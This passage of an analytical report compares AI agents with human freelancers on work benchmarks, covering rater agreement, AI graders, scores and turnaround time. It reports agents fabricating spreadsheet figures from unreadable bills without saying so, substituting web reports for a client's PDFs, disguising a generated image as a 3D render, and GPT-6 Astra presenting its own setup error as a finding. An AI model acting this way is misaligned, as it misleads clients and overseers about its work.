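The totals give *b* − *c* = 70 − 50 = 20, but the values of *b* and *c* are unknown. Tendem's result was not Good on 24 tasks, so the freelancer could have beaten it on anywhere from 0 to 24 tasks. If Tendem won 20 tasks and lost none, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about two in a million. If it won 44 and lost 24, the split least favourable to Tendem, the p-value is about 0.02. Tendem's lead over the freelancers is therefore statistically significant whatever the individual results were.

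Whether the freelancers' lead over ChatGPT Agent is statistically significant depends on the results for each task. The freelancers had 12 more Good results. The p-value is 0.0005 if they alone succeeded on 12 tasks and the agent alone on none, but about 0.24 if those counts were 50 and 38. The lead is significant only if the agent alone succeeded on nine tasks or fewer, and the expected number is about 18 if success on a task was independent for the two. Toloka could settle this by reporting how many tasks each side alone succeeded on.

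All these calculations assume that the raters' labels are correct, and they do not account for the chance that different freelancers or tasks would have given a different result.

### When 94 percent agreement is weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether the agent's work passed. The researchers aimed for at least 85 percent agreement, and reached the higher figure by revising the instructions and checking the raters' work. Because almost all the work failed, the high agreement is limited evidence that the ratings are reliable. Raters who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they are guessing.

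Suppose two raters each pass 2.5 percent of deliverables at random, matching the automation rate of the best agent in the original study. Both would pass the same deliverable 0.06 percent of the time (0.025²) and both would fail it 95.06 percent of the time (0.975²). They would agree about 95.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than the real raters did.

This does not show that the real raters were guessing. The 2.5 percent comes from majority votes, and individual raters must have passed more than that. When two raters disagree, one of their two votes is a pass, so disagreement at 5.6 percent means that at least 2.8 percent of all votes were passes.

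A rough estimate assumes that three raters voted on every deliverable, that 2.5 percent of deliverables received at least two passes, and that the 94.4 percent is the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict. On those assumptions, between 3.6 and 5.3 percent of all votes were passes. Raters would then agree by chance 93 percent of the time at the lower pass rate and 90 percent at the higher.

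Cohen's kappa, a common way to correct for chance, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Under these assumptions, kappa for the Remote Labor Index is between about 0.2 and 0.44, which is better than chance but much weaker agreement than the 94.4 percent figure suggests.

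Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, repeats the 94.4 percent agreement figure next to scores as high as 15.8 percent, for Fable 5. The agreement figure comes from the 2025 study, in which nearly everything failed, so raters would often have agreed by chance. The same figure would be strong evidence of reliable ratings at a 15.8 percent pass rate, because two raters passing work at random at that rate would agree only 73 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced raters and giving them more time.

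In the index's other ratings, where the questions were less one-sided, raters agreed less often. When they compared two AI deliverables, they could prefer either one or call them equal. They agreed 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9 percent of cases.

Two audits provide better evidence about the automation rate than the agreement figure does. In one, the team rechecked every deliverable that raters had passed, which was feasible because there were so few. The low score is therefore unlikely to include many undeserved passes. But the recheck could only lower the score, because it did not look for good work that raters had rejected.

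To look for cases in which the raters had wrongly preferred the professional's work, two of the study's authors judged one agent's deliverable for each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found none. If the true share of such mistakes were *x*, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − *x*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *x* is 5.8 percent, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is at most 5.8 percent.

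This limit is low, but it is more than twice the reported automation rate of 2.5 percent. If raters had wrongly failed 5.8 percent of the deliverables, the true rate would be about 8 percent. The audit therefore rules out the possibility that agents were already completing a large share of the projects. It provides little evidence about how often raters recognise acceptable work, because at the reported rate a random sample of 50 would contain only one or two acceptable deliverables.

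Because of the audits, the index's ratings are still better supported than those in the other two studies. Toloka reports that it made spot checks but does not give the results, and Yi and colleagues state that they did not measure agreement between raters.

### AI graders

Human rating is slow and expensive. At 11.4 minutes per rating and three ratings per project, rating one agent's 240 deliverables takes about 137 hours. GDPval takes even longer because each model makes three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each. An AI grader, a model that rates deliverables in place of a person, would make it much cheaper to test every new agent.

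For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated grader, an agent that opens the AI's and the freelancer's deliverables in real software, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. Human raters had passed 3.3 percent of the work from four older systems (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max), so the team adjusted the grader's threshold until it passed about the same share. The team then tried the grader on two newer models.

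| | Passed by human raters | Passed by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If these rates cover all 240 projects, the grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people passed 15. For Opus 4.8, the grader passed 45 and people passed 20. People therefore rejected at least 25 of the deliverables that the grader passed for each model.

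Only the newer models were a real test of the grader's accuracy, because the team had set the threshold to produce the close match on the older systems. Even with that match, the grader could have passed the wrong deliverables, as long as it passed the right number.

A bathroom renovation project in the index shows how the grader goes wrong. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic renders, which are images computed from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface detail. A client who relied on the picture would not know whether the design fitted the room.

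A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry to catch the fake. The Center for AI Safety points out that AI agents are weak at this kind of work, so an AI grader shares the limitations of the agents it grades. This weakness probably also explains why the grader failed on the newer models in particular. Older agents often handed in corrupt files or incomplete work, which is easy to detect. Newer models produce work that looks finished, and its faults show up only when someone uses the files. A grader with better computer skills might catch the fake bathroom, but better agents may make faults that are harder to find.

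The grader inflated the scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer could therefore use it to check whether a new version is an improvement. The inflated scores are not a reliable guide to how often a client will find the work acceptable. Dividing them by a fixed factor would not correct them, because the grader overstated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by 2.3.

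OpenAI's grader for GDPval has an easier task because it only judges which of two deliverables is better. It agrees with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, while the experts agree with each other 70.8 percent of the time. Chance again accounts for much of this agreement, so the five-point gap matters more than its size suggests. GDPval counts a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, which means two graders picking among the three verdicts at random would score 56 percent. The AI grader's score is about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the experts' level of agreement.

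GDPval's automated grader runs on GPT-5 and agrees less with people when it judges work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader also has no internet access, runs only Python programs and handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and still recommends grading by human experts.

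AI graders do better on narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, the grader checks each criterion separately. It agreed with human raters on 96.2 percent of verdicts, and the humans agreed with each other on 99.8 percent. About 70 percent of criteria pass in this test, so the grader and the humans would agree 57.6 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. The grader sometimes wrongly gave interactive work a failing mark after reading the code without running it.

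These results are consistent with those of the Center for AI Safety. The questions on which people agree 99.8 percent of the time leave little to judgement, whereas the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the whole job. Small errors also add up when a job has to pass every criterion. If its errors were independent, a grader that matches people on 96.2 percent of criteria would match them on all ten criteria of a job only 68 percent of the time.

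*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two ways to improve AI graders. The StartupBench test runs a separate grading session for each rubric item, a method that agreed with experts more often than a single overall judgement did. BankerToolBench gives the grader the same tools as the agent, so the grader can run code to check spreadsheet formulas. For open-ended professional work, the survey still treats expert judgement as the reference.

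The results are weaker when the grader has to judge more freely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), an AI grader was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs, which was close to the level of agreement among the human graders. When people saw the AI's scores afterwards, they called 96 percent of them acceptable or mostly acceptable. People seem to accept many scores they would not have given themselves, so their approval is a poor substitute for independent ratings.

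Using several AI graders does not necessarily help, because they can agree on a result that a person would reject. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on preparing neuroscience data for reuse. AI graders working without a reference solution had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a human rater. With a reference solution, this rose to about 0.50, still below the 0.61 between two humans. But the AI graders with the reference solution correlated with each other at 0.73, partly because they shared a standard that differed from the human one.

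## What AI agents achieve when they work alone

Success rates for AI agents working alone vary so much between tests that a figure means little without the details of the test. ChatGPT Agent's work was ready for the client on 40.4 percent of Toloka's tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index it matched the professional on only 3 of 240 projects, or 1.3 percent. The gap is even wider for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, which scores 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

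### Scores on the Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported automation rates from 0.8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5 percent for Manus. The best score rose slowly over the winter and then jumped in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety added three newer models.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
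| Opus 4.5 | by February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork scaffold) | by February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Scale Labs states that only the 230 private projects count towards the leaderboard, but a score such as 4.17 percent corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, not out of 230.

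One project is worth 0.42 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation puts the 95 percent interval at about 1 to 5 percent for Manus and 12 to 21 percent for Fable 5, so the rise between them is real. Only four projects separate the best and worst of the six original agents, so their order could be luck. The gap between Manus and Opus 4.6 is also four projects and could be luck too.

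Newer versions of a product did not always do much better. Manus 1.0 and 1.5 both scored 2.5 percent, and Manus 1.6 Max scored 2.92 percent, one project more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25 percent, also one project more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1 percent, which Clark (2026) gave in *Import AI 464* on 6 July. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the team had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out should not have biased the score much. The later figure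 of 15.8 percent is consistent with three successes among those 22 projects.

No score appears to have been published yet for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, so the 15.8 percent figure applies to the models of mid-2026. Newer models would probably do better, since they have improved at skills that the index requires. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 84.3 percent for Fable 5.1 and 67.5 percent for Fable 5. Both Fable models took a slightly modified version of the test. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, Astra scores 50.0 percent and Fable 5 scores 35.8 percent. Nobody can convert these gains into an automation rate, because a project fails if any essential part of it falls short.

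### Progress on unfinished projects

When nearly every project fails, the automation rate does not show whether an agent came close or delivered nothing. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculated Elo scores, a rating method used in chess. Raters compared two agents' deliverables for the same project and chose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both were acceptable. The professionals score 1,000 points on this scale, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen.

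Manus scored highest among the agents, with 509 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, with 411. That difference implies that raters would prefer Manus's work about 64 percent of the time. ChatGPT Agent ranked fifth by automation rate but third by points, with 454, so its failures tended to be closer to acceptable work than those of some rivals.

Elo scores are a poorer guide than automation rates to how close agents are to the professionals. Manus scores 491 points below the professionals, which implies that it would win about 5.6 percent of comparisons with them, more than twice its automation rate. The team fitted one set of scores to all the comparisons, including those between agents, so the scores need not match any single measured rate.

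The agents also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but freelancers had priced those at a total of $1,720, only 1.2 percent of the collection's $143,991 value.

### How the work fails

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the raters' written explanations from roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents by type of problem. A deliverable can have more than one type.

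| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | a childlike drawing made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | a video of 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | an empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | a house that looks different in each 3D view |

The researchers say many of the failures occurred because the agents could not check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out.

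The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and collecting data from websites. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, joined voice-overs to intro and outro music, and designed advertisements and logos. They also wrote code for interactive charts. Other AI models contributed to some of this work, because agents in the OpenHands scaffold could use separate image, speech and video generators.

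The 2026 examples have subtler faults. In one project, a tree-care company supplies a voice-over and wants an animated advertisement of about a minute that explains its process and builds trust in the brand. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation that matched the audio better. It also found Fable 5's bathroom floor plan more accurate than the other two models' plans. But it judged that a client would not accept any of Fable 5's three example deliverables, including the engagement ring, as finished work.

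The center does not report how often each type of failure now occurs. The examples suggest that broken and missing files have become rarer, but three projects are too few to measure the decline.

### How the test set-up changes the score

Brand and Burnham argued that the first round of tests probably understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour for projects that took professionals 29 hours on average, and their computers had little relevant software. They ran Linux, which does not support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. The OpenHands scaffold also strongly encouraged agents to use the generators it supplied. For video, this was Google's Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text.

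The index's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. Opus 4.5 ran under these conditions and still completed only 9 projects. More time and better software were therefore not enough for the models of that winter to score highly.

The July 2026 tests went further.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scale AI's computer-use scaffold, OpenHands, or a finished product | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added computer use |
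| Software | little relevant software installed | more than 30 professional applications |
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Separate critic agent | no | yes |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to software developers. The Center for AI Safety added a tool that lets the model take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see the result. An agent can work in Blender, a 3D modelling program, as a person would, or control it by writing code. It also gets a powerful graphics processor when a project needs one. The computers run Linux, so agents still cannot use some programs that professionals rely on.

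Letting agents operate a screen did not improve their results in 2025. GPT-5 completed four projects with a command line, where it typed instructions and ran code, and two when it could also see the screen and use a mouse. A difference of two projects could easily be chance, and the Elo scores were almost equal. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of computer use. The center does not report how the newer models perform without computer use.

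The larger budget matters mainly because of the critic, a second agent that checks the first agent's work. In 2025, every agent stopped before it had spent its $30, so a higher limit would have changed nothing. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to overrate their own output. In the July tests, the critic therefore opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. Both agents are AI, so the result still counts as work without human help.

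The center found that this loop improved the results but did not report a score without it. The critic probably shares the weaknesses of the AI graders, which accepted far too much of the newer models' work. A critic that could properly inspect 3D geometry would have rejected GPT-5.5's fake bathroom.

The budget may also have lowered some agents' scores. The center chose spending limits that agents would not reach on too many projects, which implies that they reached them on some. It plans to study how scores change with larger budgets.

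### How much of the rise comes from better models

The best score rose from 6 completed projects, by Manus, to 38, by Fable 5. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 best isolates the effect of the model, because both ran in Claude Code with the same software, time limit and critic. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. If the results were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time.

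Fable 5 had three times the budget. The center raised it because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text in which AI use is priced), and it wanted most projects to finish within the limit. The larger budget therefore paid for less than three times as much work, though it may explain a few of the 18 projects. On this evidence, roughly half of the total rise comes from changing the model in nearly the same set-up.

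The other 14 projects, the difference between Manus and Opus 4.8, can't be divided into those due to the model and those due to the set-up, because both changed. Separating the two effects would require running an old model in the new set-up, or a new model in the old one, and neither the center nor Scale Labs has published such a test.

Even that test might not neatly separate the effects of models and tools, because better models can make more use of better tools. A critic's comment that a ring's prongs look crude helps only an agent that can make finer ones. Fable 5 might have scored much lower with a one-hour limit, while a 2025 model might have gained almost nothing from being given 24 hours.

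How much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold matters little to a client, who buys both together, but it matters more for forecasts. Anyone who extrapolates the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is partly projecting a gain that will not recur, because developers can move from a poor scaffold to a good one only once.

### Higher scores on GDPval

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6 percent, when OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). The most recent official figures appear to be in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

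| Model | Wins or ties on GDPval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scores slightly below the standard one, which suggests differences of two or three points are not meaningful. The set-up affects scores on this test too. In the evaluations that Brand and Burnham reviewed, OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for running code, but ran the Claude models through Anthropic's website. Brand and Burnham think the Claude models might have done better with a scaffold such as Claude Code.

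OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still runs its own version, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. Scores are relative to a DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the leaderboard, an AI grader compared the models' work without using any human deliverables. The leaderboard can rank current models, but it doesn't show how many experts they would match.

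### A test on a research group's own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six leading models in October on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks fall into five categories and require a model to gather context and use tools. The evaluators held the models to the standards they expect of their colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65 percent of the rubric on average.

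The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a client who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

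In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but put too much information into its chart. Epoch's designer made a simpler chart that was easier to read.

Hong and colleagues report that if a person had submitted the results, Epoch would have rejected each one or sent it back for changes. AI has still improved since February 2026, when it failed all of the tasks that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate from his own work. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

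### Why the scores differ so much

The three best scores come from different models, but that explains only part of the difference between the scores. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9 percent on one test and 6.3 percent on another. The tests require different products and measure success differently.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 15.8% | 84.9% | 65% |
| What the score measures | share of projects at least as good as the professional's | share of comparisons won or tied against an expert | average share of the rubric met |
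| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | documents, spreadsheets, slides | research plans, analyses, charts |
| Credit for partly successful work | no | no | yes |

**Output format.** Most deliverables in GDPval are ordinary office files, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require the agent to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, which Brand and Burnham describe as a weakness across the whole field. Results also vary by format within GDPval. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 percent of comparisons on presentations and 45 percent on spreadsheets, but only 14 percent on plain text. If these figures exclude ties, short texts that graders found equally good may explain some of the gap. Graders may also have favored neat layouts, since they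 thought Claude especially strong on formatting.

Professionals took an average of 29 hours on projects in the index and 7 hours on tasks in GDPval. Longer projects usually have more parts that can go wrong, but agents do not fail more often on the longer projects within the index. Length therefore probably explains less of the difference in agents' results between the two benchmarks than these averages suggest.

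On GDPval, a model's work can be flawed and still win the comparison if the human expert's work is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent's work must be usable to pass, and the human work it is compared with comes from projects that went well.

A score of 100 percent therefore does not represent human ability on either test. Two equally good experts would each win as often as they lost. If 14 percent of their comparisons were ties, as they were for GPT-5.2 Pro, each would win or tie 57 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 is far above that level, so graders preferred its work to the experts' much more often than the reverse. The equivalent level for the Remote Labor Index is unknown, because nobody has hired a second group of freelancers to do the same projects. A second group would fail some of them, just as Toloka's freelancers often delivered work that was not ready. Fable 5's 15.8 percent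 is therefore closer to a newly hired freelancer's performance than a scale ending at 100 suggests.

**Partial credit.** Epoch's 65 percent average would fall to zero if results had to meet the standard for finished work, as they do on the index. The average does not mean that 65 percent of the labour is done. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, such as proposing a promising research direction, and missed the harder ones, such as designing an experiment that works. Someone still has to find and fix each mistake. The researchers see this as a possible reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* had raised the same puzzle about GDPval after models matched experts there.

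Two of the scores are lower still because their benchmarks exclude some work that AI could already do. Epoch dropped its chart task for that reason, and the Remote Labor Index left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already complete many of those projects.

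## How turnaround time is measured

Studies that compare the speed of agents and freelancers use "time" to mean three things. Turnaround time is how long the client waits in total, hands-on time is how long a person works on the job, and machine running time is how long the AI takes to produce its deliverable.

Suppose the client with the spreadsheet of mobile apps posts the job at noon on Monday. A freelancer accepts it at five, works on it for an hour that evening and another hour on Tuesday between jobs for other clients, and delivers the list at nine on Tuesday evening. The turnaround time is 33 hours, but the hands-on time is two hours. An agent that starts at once and finishes in eight minutes is about 250 times as fast measured by turnaround time and 15 times as fast measured by hands-on time. Neither comparison includes the time the client spends checking the contacts.

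Machine running time is usually the shortest of the three, but it grows with the size of the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long jobs in ordinary computer programs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Both figures come from simulations of the models' response times. The client can do something else while an agent runs, or run several at once, so an hour of machine time is much less of a burden than an hour of a person's work.

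### Toloka's timestamps

For the *Tendem* study, Toloka pasted each task by hand into the public version of each service so that the measured times would include the delays customers face. It recorded when it created the task, when human work started and when the final result arrived, and used these times to calculate the connection and execution times.

| Hours | Tendem (hybrid) | Upwork freelancer | ChatGPT Agent |
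|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, median | 2.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Execution, median | 10.5 | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| Total, median | 16.4 | 35.0 | 0.1 |
| Connection, average | 4.8 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Execution, average | 20.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Total, average | 25.7 | 52.7 | 0.2 |

Tendem's median connection and execution times add up to 13.1 hours, more than three hours short of its median total, because medians don't necessarily add up. A median is the value for the middle job, and the middle job by total time is rarely the middle one by both connection and execution time. Suppose three jobs have connection times of 1, 3 and 20 hours and execution times of 30, 10 and 8 hours. The medians are 3 and 10 hours, but the totals are 31, 13 and 28 hours, with a median of 28. Averages do add up, and here they are 8 and 16 hours, for an average total of 24.

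On average, Tendem's total turnaround is 27 hours shorter than the freelancers', with about 10 hours coming from faster connection and 17 from faster execution. More than a third of the saving therefore comes from starting sooner. That doesn't require AI, since an agency with enough freelancers on call could also start sooner.

The freelancers' connection time also depends on how quickly Toloka chose among the applicants. Half of its jobs started within 4.6 hours, but a client who takes a day or two to read proposals would wait much longer.

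The freelancers' median execution time was 27 hours, but most of that must be sleep and other jobs, since nobody would work that long without a break on a $50 job. Tendem's 10.5 hours probably include similar gaps, since its experts also have other things to do. Any deadline in the job post also matters, because freelancers may not deliver until the work is due. Toloka reports neither the deadlines nor the hours that freelancers and experts spent working.

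Times also vary widely from job to job. The freelancers' total time has a standard deviation of 58.8 hours, larger than its average. Treating the two sets of times as independent gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for Tendem's lead of 14 to 40 hours on the average and 4 to 33 hours on the median. Tendem was faster on these tasks, but the widely quoted 53 percent cut in median time could easily be much smaller or larger in another sample.

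### Working time on screen

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring hands-on time because they recorded people at work. Their tool logged each key press and scroll separately, so they merged consecutive ones. They also counted two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click. These steps reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. They compared the human recordings with 64 agent runs.

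The researchers compared how people and agents worked using software that split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related pieces and described the goal of each step. Agents that reached the end of a task shared about 83 percent of their steps with people who worked without AI, and almost always took them in the same order. But people used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos.

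On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agent took 88.3 percent less time and 96.4 percent fewer actions than the person. The figures are nearly the same when failed attempts are included, at 88.6 and 96.6 percent, so the agents' speed does not come from giving up early.

The time saving is more meaningful than the reduction in actions, because an agent can write an entire file in one action, while a person types the same text in many short bursts. The times are less distorted, but ChatGPT Agent and Manus show them only to the minute, so they can be off by up to 60 seconds. That matters little for an hour's work but is a noticeable share of an eight-minute run.

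*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a similar result for experts. The AI system took 87.4 percent less time than an expert working alone, or roughly 7 minutes instead of 54. An expert who used AI took about 41 minutes, but that smaller saving could be due to chance. Most of the time saved therefore came from removing the expert, which also removes the expert's checks on the work.

An 88.3 percent time saving makes an agent about 8.5 times as fast as a person. By Toloka's timestamps, ChatGPT Agent was about 270 times as fast as the freelancers (Toloka's product page gives the agent's median time more precisely, as 0.13 hours). The two studies used different tasks and agents, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what was timed. If the 8.5 ratio also held for Toloka's tasks, the agent's eight minutes would correspond to a little over an hour of hands-on work by a person, about 3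 percent of the 35 hours the client waited.

### Faults that take time to find

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study had success rates 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's, as measured by programs that checked each stage of the task. Agents tend to write in formats such as Markdown and HTML, and often failed when they had to produce the Word and PowerPoint files that people use. Some agents misread instructions, for example by grouping entries by date when nobody had asked for it.

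The researchers were more worried about invented data. One task, which people found trivial, required an agent to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The agent could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished Excel file without mentioning the problem. In another case, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it searched the web for company reports and used those instead. This may be harmless when the reports are public, but it would not work for a client's private files.

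Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to make things up by rewarding them for their output without checking the steps that led to it. People in the study sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who built a company landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's page suited only a laptop.

These faults affect time as well as quality. A client can reject an empty file in seconds, but invented expenses look just like real ones. To find them, the client has to reopen the bills and compare each figure, which is a large part of the original job. An agent's speed advantage therefore depends on how long its work takes to check, which the 88.3 percent time saving leaves out.

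*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on auditing documents, has the same gap. The agents' median running times were 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors. Those estimates exclude review by a senior auditor and the correction of errors, so the test does not show how much time an audit firm would save.

### Adding review and repair

Patwardhan and colleagues include checking in their estimate for GDPval. They imagine an expert who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

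*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of deliverables that the expert accepts, and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone.

For GDPval's 220 public tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes. The task writers estimated these times, and other members of their occupation checked them. *R* averages 109 minutes, based on software that tracked how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes. The researchers set *w* to the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work, which was 39 percent for GPT-5. The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

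The researchers also calculated the expected time if the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is acceptable. This time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*, because the average number of attempts is 1/*w*.

| Model | Preferred to the expert | Speed, model alone | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost ratio, one try | Cost ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
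| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A ratio above 1 means the expert saves time or money. GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but using it slows the expert down because so few of its deliverables are good enough to use. The expert breaks even when *w* equals (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28 percent here. If each new attempt goes no better than the last, the threshold is the same for one try and for repeated tries, so an expert who loses time on the first attempt will lose more by trying again. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to go somewhat better in practice, because the expert can explain what went wrong and gets quicker at reviewing.

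The formula counts a tie as a failure and assumes that the expert redoes every failed deliverable from scratch, although many faults would take only minutes to fix. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how studies measure time saved by AI, drops this assumption and calculates lower and upper limits on the speed-up. If every deliverable that fails to beat the expert's needs a full redo, GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of 1.12. If none needs any repair, the expected time is only *M* + *R*, and the speed-up is 404/113.5 = 3.56. Better output cannot raise the speed-up above 3.56 as long as the expert spends 109 minutes on each review. OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster referred only to machine running time.

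Other reasonable assumptions give results between these limits.

| Assumption for GPT-5, one try | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate | 1.12× |
| The expert's own work needs an equally long review | 1.20× |
| The task takes the expert 9.5 hours | 1.24× |
| The expert redoes only bad or catastrophic work | about 2.2× |
| No work needs repair | 3.56× |

The second row assumes that a manager or colleague would check a person's work too. The third uses the mean of 9.49 hours that the GDPval paper lists elsewhere for the same 220 tasks, instead of 404 minutes (6.7 hours). The fourth assumes that the expert redoes only work rated bad or catastrophic. About 29 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables were rated that way in a follow-up, and at most 61 percent of its deliverables lost, so the expert would redo no more than 18 percent of all tasks.

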